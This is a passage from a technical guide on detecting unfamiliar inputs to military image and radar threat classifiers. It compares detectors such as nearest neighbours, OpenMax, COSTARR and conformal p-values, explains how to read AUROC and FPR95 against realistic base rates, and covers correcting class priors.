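A developer can avoid the bell-curve assumption by keeping all the training features and measuring the distance to the closest ones. Sun and colleagues introduced this detector, deep k-nearest neighbours. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used it at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar inputs. The procedure is as follows:

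1. Choose a reference set of familiar inputs, pass each one through the network and record its features.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length.
3. For each reference vector, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference vectors. With k = 10, this is the distance to the tenth closest.
4. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With 10,000 reference inputs, the 9,900th distance is the threshold, because 1% of the reference inputs lie beyond it.
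5. For a new input, compute the features, divide by their length and find the distance to the k-th nearest reference vector. Flag the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

For example, with k = 1, suppose a new input has features (3, 4), which are normalised to (0.6, 0.8), and the closest reference vector is (0.8, 0.6). The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.28. If the threshold is 0.20, the detector flags the input.

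In the tests by Rainey and colleagues, the detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images from the familiar distribution, slightly more than intended. A small excess is unsurprising because the network had trained on images from slightly shallower angles. Networks also usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on training images tends to be too strict.

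The choice of k matters more when data is scarce. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or atypical reference image can make a foreign object look familiar. A larger k protects against this but can cause the detector to flag known objects from rare classes. If the reference set has only eight images of a friendly vehicle and k is 10, the tenth-nearest neighbour of every such vehicle belongs to another class, and the detector may flag them all as unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and k = 200 for a set with 100 classes.

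Memory use is the main drawback. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 images takes about 100 megabytes, which is trivial for a ground station but perhaps not for a small drone. Modern approximate search methods take only milliseconds, even for billions of images.

Published comparisons of the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors disagree. Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis on the CIFAR-10 network. On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, nearest neighbours did worse, with 48.9% against 42.5% for the old Mahalanobis detector and 34.9% for the new one. The results also depend on what the foreign images show. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Mahalanobis let through 9% of house numbers and nearest neighbours 28%. For photographs of places, Mahalanobis let through 84% and nearest neighbours 48%, so a developer who had tested only on house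 numbers would have picked the worse detector for places.

### Adding a probability for "none of these"

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, which replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an unknown class. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training examples and measures each example's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance $d_k$ from the average of class $k$ into a probability $F_k(d_k)$ that the input is an outlier for that class.

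OpenMax then moves part of the score of each leading class to the unknown class, which has the number 0:

$$\hat z_k = z_k\,\bigl(1 - r_k F_k(d_k)\bigr), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_k z_k\, r_k F_k(d_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is a weight that is largest for the top-scoring class. Softmax over the revised scores gives the final probabilities. Suppose a contact has logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", and its distance from the average tank gives an outlier probability of 0.9. If only the top class is revised, with a weight of 1, the "tank" score falls from 4 to 0.4 and the remaining 3.6 goes to "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has about 76%, "truck" 15%, "bus" 6% and "tank" 3%.

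The 76% looks like a posterior, but it was calculated without any data on unknown objects, so *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls it a pseudo-probability. Bendale and Boult also point out that the method can miss a new class closely related to a known one. An unfamiliar species of shark produces much the same pattern of logits as a familiar species, and a new variant of tank would presumably resemble known variants in the same way. Bendale and Boult therefore recommend rejecting low-confidence inputs as well.

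*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Boult co-wrote, is harsher about OpenMax. It says the method did not do much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. It attributes many failures to the last step of classification, where the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit. Suppose one feature responds to large rotating blades. It doesn't help separate tanks from trucks, so its weight for "tank" is close to zero. A combine harvester may activate it strongly, but the logit for "tank" hardly changes, so any detector that uses only logits misses this sign that the input is unfamiliar.

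COSTARR uses the features both before and after weighting. If $F$ is the feature vector and $W_m$ the weights for the predicted class $m$, it multiplies them entry by entry to get $H_m$ and joins $F$ and $H_m$ into one long vector. It then computes the cosine of the angle between this vector and the average one for class $m$:

$$S(x) = \lambda_m \times \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos\theta_m\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the top logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a low score means the input is unfamiliar. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for unknown images that the network put in that class, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37. The method needs the last layer's weights and one stored average per class, but no retraining. If the network mislabels a familiar object, COSTARR compares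 it with the wrong class's average and tends to reject it. Rabinowitz and colleagues regard this as a possible advantage, since the label was wrong anyway.

### Training with sample outliers

All these detectors work without any examples of unfamiliar objects. A developer who can collect some, and can retrain the network, has another option. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

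$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outlier}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second penalises the network for giving a sample outlier unequal class probabilities; with three classes, equal probabilities would be one third each. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant that pushes the energy of familiar inputs below one limit and the energy of outliers above another.

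Retraining with outliers greatly improves detection on benchmarks. For the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score had an FPR95 of 33% without retraining. Outlier exposure lowered the softmax detector's FPR95 to 8.5%, and the energy variant reached 3.3%. However, the outliers were a huge and varied collection of photographs from the web, and the test images were mostly photographs too. No comparable collection of radar images exists for most military sensors.

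The choice of training outliers can determine which unfamiliar inputs a classifier detects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An air-defence classifier whose "unknown" examples are all birds and balloons might likewise fail to flag a new cruise missile as unknown.

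Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it cut accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of inputs. Developers who use this method need to retest the classifier under varied weather, angles and terrain after retraining.

### Why density models can prefer foreign images

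A generative density model seems the most direct solution. It learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training inputs without using their labels, and the detector flags inputs with low density. Normalizing flows, which transform a simple distribution into a complicated one step by step, can compute this density exactly. The developer has to train a second model, which is often large, but doesn't need examples of unfamiliar inputs.

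In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed that deep generative models can fail completely at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags low-density inputs would therefore flag the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones.

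A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But the person tossing the coin will almost certainly never see 100 heads, because only one sequence has 100 heads and more than 10^28 have exactly 60. The same thing can happen with images, which have thousands of pixels. The most probable image can be a bland one near the average of the training data that looks like none of the training images.

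The pixel values of the house-number images have a similar average to those of the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it, so the images fall in the region where the model assigns its highest densities. Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to this difference in variance. For a military sensor, the obvious danger is that a density model might rate a smooth, low-contrast image from a faulty or jammed receiver as highly typical.

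A detector can try to correct for this by also flagging inputs whose density is too high. Li and colleagues object that different definitions of a typical density flag different inputs, and that there is little basis for choosing between them. Their more basic objection is that, by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign}) / p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, and a density model supplies only the denominator.

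In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the same density to −2 and 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is probably foreign. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A bad model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, which gives it a higher AUROC of 0.92. Densities also depend on the units, so converting radar amplitudes to decibels can change which of two images has the higher density, even though the conversion preserves the information in each image.

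### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it. A detector can compare an image with the name of each class on the list and flag it if no name fits well. This method requires no training images of the classes, which is useful when a new type of vehicle appears.

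If the detector applies softmax to the similarities, it again divides 100% among the names on the list, so some versions add names from outside the list. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 with "tank", 0.22 with "truck" and 0.20 with "bus", and the model multiplies these by 100 before softmax. "Tank" gets 99.9%. If the developer adds "combine harvester" and its similarity is 0.31, the harvester gets 73% and "tank" only 27%. The detector adds up the probabilities of the names outside the list and flags the image if the total is high.

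The added names are a form of outlier exposure that uses words instead of pictures, and they have a similar weakness. A secret drone with no common name, or a decoy that looks like a tank, may match a name on the list at least as well as any added name. The web also has far fewer captioned radar images than photographs, so developers should not assume that a model trained on web captions can interpret a radar echo.

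Developers can also use only the image part of such a model to extract features. On one large CLIP network further trained on ImageNet, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 31.5% for softmax confidence, 28.2% for the old Mahalanobis detector and 22.4% for the new one. These are good results within their comparison, but several networks trained without captions did about as well.

### What a threshold can guarantee

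Every detector above produces a score with no natural scale, so a developer can interpret an energy of −7 or a distance of 0.28 only by comparing it with the scores of familiar inputs. Conformal p-values make this comparison with a guarantee that holds for any detector, even a poor one.

The developer sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training and computes their scores, with higher scores meaning stranger. For a new input with score $s$, the conformal p-value is

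$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of set-aside scores that are at least } s}{n + 1}$$

The detector flags the input if $p$ is at most the chosen rate, say 1%. For example, if 4 of 999 set-aside inputs are at least as strange as the new one, then $p = 5/1000 = 0.5\%$, so the detector flags it. A p-value can be as low as 1% only if there are at least 99 set-aside inputs.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new input is familiar and comes from the same source as the set-aside ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n + 1$ scores, so the chance that it is in the top 1% is at most 1%. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, and it holds however the detector works.

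The 1% rate is an average over possible choices of the set-aside inputs. With 999 of them, the true rate for a particular system will usually be between 0.7% and 1.3%, but with only 99 it can easily be zero or 2%. The rate can also vary sharply between classes. If a rare friendly vehicle makes up 2% of contacts, a detector could flag 40% of those vehicles and 0.2% of everything else while flagging only 1% overall. To give each familiar class its own 1% limit, a stricter version computes a separate p-value against the set-aside examples of each class and flags an input only if all of these p-values are at or below 1%.

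Symmetry fails if the set-aside inputs come from a different source than those in use. A thousand images from one flight on a clear day are a poor guide to how often the detector will flag familiar vehicles in rain. The limit also applies to each reading separately, so a detector with a 1% chance of flagging each reading has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent readings of the same airliner.

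Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs. A detector that ignores the sensor and flags 1% of inputs at random satisfies it, but misses 99% of new weapons. A contractor's promise of "no more than 1% false flags, mathematically guaranteed" can therefore be true of a useless detector. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches requires testing it on unfamiliar inputs.

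### Whether the detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a problem that better formulas cannot fix. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which label to assign, and feature distances measure how unusual the network's internal representation of the input is. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a network only to sort known classes does not require it to learn what would distinguish such inputs.

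In one experiment, researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet networks had low confidence in their labels for familiar photographs that showed several objects at once, and logit scores could hardly distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

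Several popular remedies do not remove the problem:

- **Combining scores.** Adding a logit score to a feature distance helped on some image sets but not others, and when the features of two objects coincide, both scores fail together.
- **Ensembles and Bayesian networks.** These measure how much the answer would change if training had gone slightly differently. As the familiar data grows, the possible networks agree more and more, on foreign inputs as well, so the warning fades as the training set improves.
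- **Larger networks.** Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign features, which no real developer could do, to estimate the best achievable result. On a difficult set of foreign images, even a very large network pre-trained on web images still had an error of more than 5%.

That last figure could also be used to answer the argument. An AUROC of nearly 0.95 on a hard test is still useful, though actual detectors did worse than this ideal one. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but they measured it with a linear rule, and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. COSTARR also partly answers the argument, since it recovers information that the last layer discards, but it cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Sun and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours can match the best possible detector, but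 their proof concerns distances between features a network already has, so it does not help with the dog example.

Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this method also has limits. If a foreign object sometimes produces the same readings as a familiar one, no detector can separate those cases. Suppose the distributions of familiar and foreign readings overlap by 30%, measured as the area under the lower of the two density curves. Then the rate of false flags and the rate of misses must total at least 30%, so a detector that flags 1% of familiar inputs must miss at least 29% of foreign ones. Computing features from the readings can increase this overlap, as it did for cats and dogs, but can never reduce it.

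*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if one algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every distribution under consideration. The paper proves that this is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and foreign inputs overlap. The best decision within the overlap depends on how common foreign inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar data. Even without overlap, an algorithm that has never encountered foreign inputs must guess where the familiar region ends, and if any foreign distribution is possible, at least one will fall on the wrong side of that boundary.

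The theorems rule out a universal detector but still allow a good one for a restricted set of unfamiliar inputs, and Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which learning is possible. An air-defence crew only needs protection against unfamiliar inputs that could plausibly occur. The system's developer can list these, such as new drones, unfamiliar airliners, decoys and receiver faults, and choose a detector that works on realistic examples of each.

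### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor supplies only logits | Energy and maximum softmax probability, keeping whichever tests better on this network | Either can fail badly on a particular network |
| Features are available, with many more training images than features | Mahalanobis++ | A new object shares its features with a known class |
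| Features do not fit a bell curve, or there are too few images to estimate the covariance | Deep k-nearest neighbours | Flags familiar classes with fewer than k examples |
| The last layer's weights are available, and wrong labels matter as much as new classes | COSTARR | Also rejects known objects that the classifier mislabels |
| The developer can retrain and has examples of likely surprises from the same sensor | Outlier exposure | Misses surprises unlike the examples, and can reduce accuracy in new conditions |
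| The input is an ordinary photograph, and likely surprises have common names | Vision-language model with added names | Objects without a good name |
| Smooth or nearly blank images from sensor faults are likely | Mahalanobis++, tested on simulated faults | A density model may rate these images as normal |
| Operators can tolerate only a fixed rate of flags on familiar inputs | Conformal p-values on top of any detector | Says nothing about missed unfamiliar inputs |

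## Checking whether the detector works on military sensor data

Most published comparisons of detectors use photographs, and a detector that does well on photographs may fail on radar or infrared images. Anyone deciding whether to accept a threat classifier therefore needs test results from the kind of sensor the classifier will use. They also need to understand the two usual measures, AUROC and FPR95, which are easy to misread.

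### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a classifier encounters 10,000 objects, of which 1%, or 100, are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the flags are correct.

This detector would score very well on the measures papers usually publish. Its FPR95 is 20%, since it misses 20 of the 100 unfamiliar objects, and its AUROC is about 0.96 if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. But neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar objects are. AUROC compares one familiar object with one unfamiliar one, while operators receive 99 familiar objects for every unfamiliar one.

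The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same 14%. A flag is 16 times as probable for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one (80% divided by 5%), so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99. The same detector's flags would be right 64% of the time if 10% of objects were unfamiliar, and less than 2% of the time if only 0.1% were. The absence of a flag is right much more often, since only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged objects (0.2%) are unfamiliar, but this is mostly because only 1% of all the objects were unfamiliar to begin with.

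AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all familiar objects, which no crew would accept. FPR95 describes a single threshold, which may not be the one the crew needs. If the crew can't check 495 false flags, the developer might raise the threshold until the detector flags only 1% of familiar objects. With the same bell curves, this gives 99 false flags and 56 correct ones, so 36% of flags are correct, but the detector misses 44 unfamiliar objects instead of 20. A useful test report gives the share of unfamiliar objects caught at a false-flag rate the crew can tolerate, and the number of correct and false flags to expect at a realistic base rate.

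A good AUROC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold works. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five listed vehicles from the ten in MSTAR and used a Mahalanobis detector to flag the five unlisted ones. They set the threshold for each listed vehicle at the highest score among its training images. With all 1,784 training images, the AUROC was 0.93, but the detector flagged only 9% of the images of unlisted vehicles. With 180 training images, the AUROC was still 0.85, but the detector flagged about 98% of the images of listed vehicles along with all those of unlisted ones.

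In both cases the detector ranked the images fairly well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. With many training images, a single odd one can raise the highest training score too far. With few images, the network probably fits them so closely that every new image looks strange by comparison. Setting the threshold on familiar images held out from training avoids both problems, if there are enough of them.

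### Whether a flag means a wrong label

Operators may take a flag to mean that the classifier's label is probably wrong. Rainey and colleagues tested that assumption on radar images.

The researchers trained 50 copies of a small network, each with different random starting weights, on 806 simulated radar images of ten vehicle types from the SAMPLE dataset. During training, they added enough random noise to severely alter the images, because this helps a network trained on simulated images to recognise measured ones. The networks' accuracy on a validation set of measured images was between 11% and 26% without the noise and between 73% and 92% with it. The researchers chose the noise level using some of the measured images that they later used for testing, so their accuracy figures for measured images may be slightly too high.

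The nearest-neighbour detector used a 1% threshold and compared each new image with 10,000 of the noisy simulated images. The researchers then looked closely at four networks, A to D, chosen to range from the least to the most accurate on the validation set.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean simulated images:** flagged | 66% | 92% | 48% | 91% |
| Classified correctly | 98% | 91% | 99% | 93% |
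| **Measured images, 13.5° to 17.5°:** flagged | 30% | 30% | 16% | 32% |
| Classified correctly | 69% | 80% | 81% | 87% |
| Classified correctly, unflagged only | 76% | 85% | 83% | 92% |
| Classified correctly, flagged only | 52% | 69% | 72% | 78% |
| **Measured images, 30°:** flagged | 88% | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| Classified correctly | 26% | 68% | 45% | 81% |

The detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated images, although the networks classified 91% to 99% of them correctly. The flags were correct in the sense that images without noise come from a different distribution than images with noise. But the networks had learned to classify vehicles despite the noise, so removing it did little harm. With network B, an operator who discarded every flagged image would have lost 1,135 correct labels and avoided 103 wrong ones. Network B was right more often on flagged clean images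 (92%) than on unflagged ones (83%).

The detector flagged far fewer of the measured images, between 16% and 32%, yet the networks classified them less accurately. Anyone using the share of flagged images to predict which set the networks would classify less accurately would have picked the wrong one. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a classifier can work on a given set of images.

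However, their own table supports a more favourable view of flagging individual images. On the measured images, all four networks were 11 to 24 percentage points less accurate when an image was flagged than when it was not. For network D, holding back the flagged images would have removed 96 of its 172 errors, but also 336 correct labels. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on whether a person can quickly check the images held back. The measured images are the closest of the sets to what a fielded radar would produce, so this result deserves at least as much weight as the one for clean simulated images.

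The results for images taken at 30° are harder to interpret, because there are only 114 images and they show just two of the ten vehicle types. The detector flagged between 82% and 96% of them, while accuracy ranged from 26% for network A to 81% for network D, which also had the most flags. Across all 50 networks, accuracy on this set ranged from about 11% to 96%, even though every network had the same design and training images. Comparing flagged with unflagged images means little here, because network D had only five unflagged images.

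Networks with fewer flags tended to be more accurate on the measured images near the training angle. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.36, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between networks. There was no statistically significant correlation on the other three sets of radar images.

These results come from one small type of network and one detector, though the researchers mention that a second detector led them to a similar conclusion. A developer could probably remove many of the flags on clean images by adding clean images to the reference set, because a nearest-neighbour detector treats whatever is in that set as familiar. This works only for conditions the developer has thought of and can collect or simulate.

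### Easy tests and hard tests

Rainey and colleagues also gave their detector 7,200 greyscale photographs of small objects and 7,200 images of random noise. It flagged every image with all four networks. A contractor could truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate, but a radar classifier is unlikely to receive a photograph of a household object. It is much more likely to receive a radar image of a vehicle that resembles those on its list.

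Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, ran easy and hard tests on the same classifier at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The classifier learned to recognise seven MSTAR vehicles from between 1 and 25 labelled images of each, and the other three vehicles served as the hard test. The choice of vehicles was random, and the results are averages over 250 runs. The features came from a network that had already trained on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships. In one version of the classifier, these images also served as sample outliers for outlier exposure. The detector used softmax confidence. With 25 labelled images per vehicle, the AUROC was as follows:

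| Unfamiliar images | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Simulated radar images of other vehicles, on roads | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Simulated radar images of other vehicles, on grass | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| The three MSTAR vehicles left off the list | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With outlier exposure, the detector was nearly perfect on noise and clearly worse on unlisted vehicles. The gap was much larger when the classifier had only one labelled image per vehicle: the AUROC was 0.985 for noise but 0.56 for unlisted vehicles, which is little better than guessing. More labelled images greatly improved detection of unlisted vehicles but hardly changed detection of noise, so a developer who tested only on noise would not have noticed that the detector needed more data.

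Easy tests are still worth running because failing one reveals a serious fault in the detector. Without outlier exposure, the AUROC for noise was only 0.21, so the detector usually rated noise as more familiar than a listed vehicle. However, passing one is almost no evidence of how the detector will handle unlisted vehicles.

Inkawhich then compared the scores of unlisted vehicles with those of listed vehicles seen at 30°, after training on images taken at 17°. The classifier had low confidence on both groups, and their scores overlapped heavily, so a threshold that caught most unlisted vehicles would also flag most of the listed ones at 30°. An operator who sees a flag on an image taken at a steep angle therefore can't tell whether the object is unlisted or is a listed vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle. The distinction matters because a second pass at a shallower angle could identify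 a listed vehicle but not an unlisted one.

The result of a hard test also depends on which vehicles are on the list. In another experiment, Lee and Kim trained a network on a self-propelled howitzer, the BMP-2 and three wheeled armoured vehicles. The unlisted vehicles were a bulldozer, a truck, two tanks and an anti-aircraft gun. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.91 and an FPR95 of 32%. They then swapped the two groups, keeping the network design and test images the same and the number of training images about the same. The AUROC fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and the FPR95 rose to 94%. With thresholds set on the training images, the detector caught 80% of the unlisted vehicles before the swap and 9% after.

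OpenMax's AUROC also fell after the swap, from 0.74 to 0.62. Lee and Kim propose subtracting the features of pairs of images, so that background common to both cancels out, and applying the detector to the differences. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC after the swap from 0.45 to 0.63, which is still poor, and lowered its AUROC before the swap from 0.91 to 0.87. Anyone who had seen results from only one of the two arrangements would have badly misjudged the detector.

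Results on infrared images depend on the list in a similar way. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) describes a detector that adds a second network to an existing classifier. The second network learns from the same images of listed vehicles as the classifier. For each class, the detector multiplies the second network's score by the classifier's probability. The researchers tested it on a public US Army set of mid-wave infrared images, which record heat. The set covers 11 classes of military and civilian vehicles and equipment.

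With seven classes listed and four unlisted, the new method's AUROC was 0.90. It fell to 0.79 when all the listed classes were tracked vehicles and all the unlisted ones were wheeled, while the three other methods scored between 0.53 and 0.67. With wheeled classes listed and tracked ones unlisted, the new method scored 0.87 and the others between 0.45 and 0.80.

The detector has trouble with wheels when every vehicle on its list has tracks. Tracks don't help the network tell the listed vehicles apart, so training does little to make the network represent them. The network that could not separate dogs from cats had the same problem. The images were also only 32 pixels on each side, which may have hidden much of the difference between wheels and tracks.

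The infrared study also shows that the detector can get worse when the classifier gets more accurate. Replacing the network with a ResNet-18 raised accuracy on the listed classes from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. A contractor who upgrades the classifier therefore has to test the detector again.

### Ships and sea clutter

Researchers working with maritime data often use "unfamiliar" more broadly. They treat the empty sea as familiar and anything else as unfamiliar, so their detectors flag any object, whether or not its class is new. A high score on such a test does not show that the detector could distinguish a new type of warship from a known one.

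Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, stay closer to the narrower sense. They studied a classifier that separates ships from clutter in optical satellite images, and found that two newer methods identified unknown images better than OpenMax. They write that this lets an operator know whether to believe the classifier. The radar results of Rainey and colleagues suggest caution about that claim, because in nearly every case most of the labels on flagged images were correct.

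Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, looked for ships in satellite radar images using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their detector flips, rotates or shifts an image and measures whether the model's output changes in the same way. They expected this to happen less consistently for unfamiliar images. The model had been trained on photographs of scenes, not on radar images. With patches of open sea as the familiar images, the AUROC was 0.853 for patches with ships from the same dataset and a perfect 1.000 for ships from another dataset.

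The detector may have achieved its perfect score by responding to differences in the sensor or the processing, because the sea patches all came from one dataset and the ships from another. A fairer test would also include empty sea from the second dataset. For ships from the same dataset as the sea patches, the paper reports an FPR95 of zero and an AUROC of 0.853, which can't both be right. If no ship is accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of the sea patches, every ship scores as stranger than those 95%, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95. Readers can check any published result in the same way, because the AUROC can never be lower than 0.95 × (1 − FPR95).

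Some of the same researchers also worked with radar echoes that had not been turned into images. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it. They trained it on sea echoes with no targets, and the detector flags echoes that the network reconstructs poorly. They tested the detector on two recordings of the sea off South Africa, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. They compared it with classical detectors that estimate the local clutter from neighbouring ranges and then look for an echo with the shape a target would produce.

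The hardest targets to find are those moving neither towards the radar nor away from it, because the echo from the sea is also concentrated around zero speed relative to the radar. For these targets, the learned detector alone did not beat the best classical one on either recording. It became useful after the researchers used neighbouring ranges to remove the correlations typical of the local clutter and combined its output with the classical detector's. The combination could then find targets whose echoes were about 0.5 to 2 decibels weaker (roughly 11% to 37% less power). At most other speeds, the learned detector alone beat the classical ones. A navy would therefore have good reason to add such a detector to its existing processing rather than replace that processing.

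The results at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1% again don't account for the base rate. The recordings cover 96 distances, and the detector tests 16 speeds at each, so one look at the sea involves 1,536 tests. At 1%, about 15 of them produce false alarms even when nothing is there. If one boat is present and the detector finds it, about one alarm in 16 is correct. An operational radar would need a far lower false-alarm rate, and results at 1% don't show which detector would be better at that rate.

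### What public datasets cannot show

Almost all of these results come from public data, while the systems that armed forces buy are trained on images that outsiders can't examine. Lee and Kim write that the near-perfect results on MSTAR do not carry over to real applications, because the datasets available for those are too small, too poor and incomplete. A classified system could also do better than the public ones, for example if its owner has a sharper radar and many more images of each vehicle.

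The experiment with swapped lists changed only which vehicles were listed, yet it shows how little a public score can predict. A classified system will usually differ in its list, sensor, network and training data all at once, so a score on MSTAR cannot be used to predict, even roughly, how well that system's detector will perform.

Public tests also have unrealistic base rates. In Lee and Kim's experiments with five listed and five unlisted vehicles, about half of the test images showed unlisted ones. That proportion is sensible for measuring a detector but far from what most operators would encounter, and the true rate in a given theatre may be secret or unknown.

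Test datasets, including secret ones, are also limited to objects that somebody has already measured or simulated. They don't include a weapon that an opponent has kept hidden, so testers have to use known objects as stand-ins and can't be sure how closely these resemble it.

Public results are more informative when they show a failure. If a detector fails on an unlisted MSTAR vehicle, buyers of other systems have reason to look for the same kind of failure, but a success gives them little assurance about their own systems.

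The buyer can look for such failures with the system's own data. For a list of ten vehicles, the developer trains ten networks, each with one vehicle left out, and tests each detector on the missing vehicle. The developer also tests listed vehicles at new angles and on new terrain, to find out how many the same threshold would flag. The worst of the ten results matters more than the average, because an opponent's new vehicle may well resemble the one that the detector missed most often. The ten networks all differ slightly from the one that will go into service, and training them takes ten times the computing, but small radar networks need little. Rainey and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than an hour on a single workstation. An armed force could run the procedure on classified images and give its overseers only the table of results.

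## Setting the prior probability of a threat

Even a good detector for unfamiliar inputs does not correct a wrong prior. The arithmetic for correcting it is simple, but it requires an estimate of how common threats are, which is much harder to get.

### The prior hidden in the training data

The proportion of each class in the training data acts as a hidden prior in a network's probabilities. Developers often choose an even mix, since a network that gets one missile in every 10,000 examples learns little about missiles. Some repeat the examples of rare classes or give them extra weight during training, which changes the prior in much the same way as collecting more of them. A buyer therefore needs to ask the developer for this adjusted mix as well as the number of images in each class.

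Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for replacing this prior without retraining. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the training data, $\pi'_k$ its share in use, and $p(k \mid x)$ the classifier's original probability for it. The corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}\; p(k \mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_j \dfrac{\pi'_j}{\pi_j}\; p(j \mid x)}$$

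By Bayes' rule, dividing $p(k \mid x)$ by the old prior leaves a number proportional to the likelihood of the reading under class $k$. Multiplying by $\pi'_k$ applies the new prior, and the denominator makes the results sum to one again.

The network's probabilities for the earlier contact were 84% for "tank", 11% for "truck" and 4% for "bus". If it learned from equal numbers of each and is used on a road where 1% of vehicles are tanks, 79% trucks and 20% buses, the ratios of new to old priors are 0.03, 2.37 and 0.6. The corrected probabilities are about 8% for "tank", 84% for "truck" and 8% for "bus", so the label changes from "tank" to "truck" even though the image and the network are the same.

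The correction is accurate only if the original probabilities are. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks gives some tracks a 99.9% probability of being hostile, but only 95% of such tracks in its test data are hostile. That error looks small, but if only one track in 1,000 is hostile in use, the correction turns the network's 99.9% into 50% and the true 95% into 1.9%. A developer therefore has to check calibration before changing the prior, particularly if the new prior is far from the old one.

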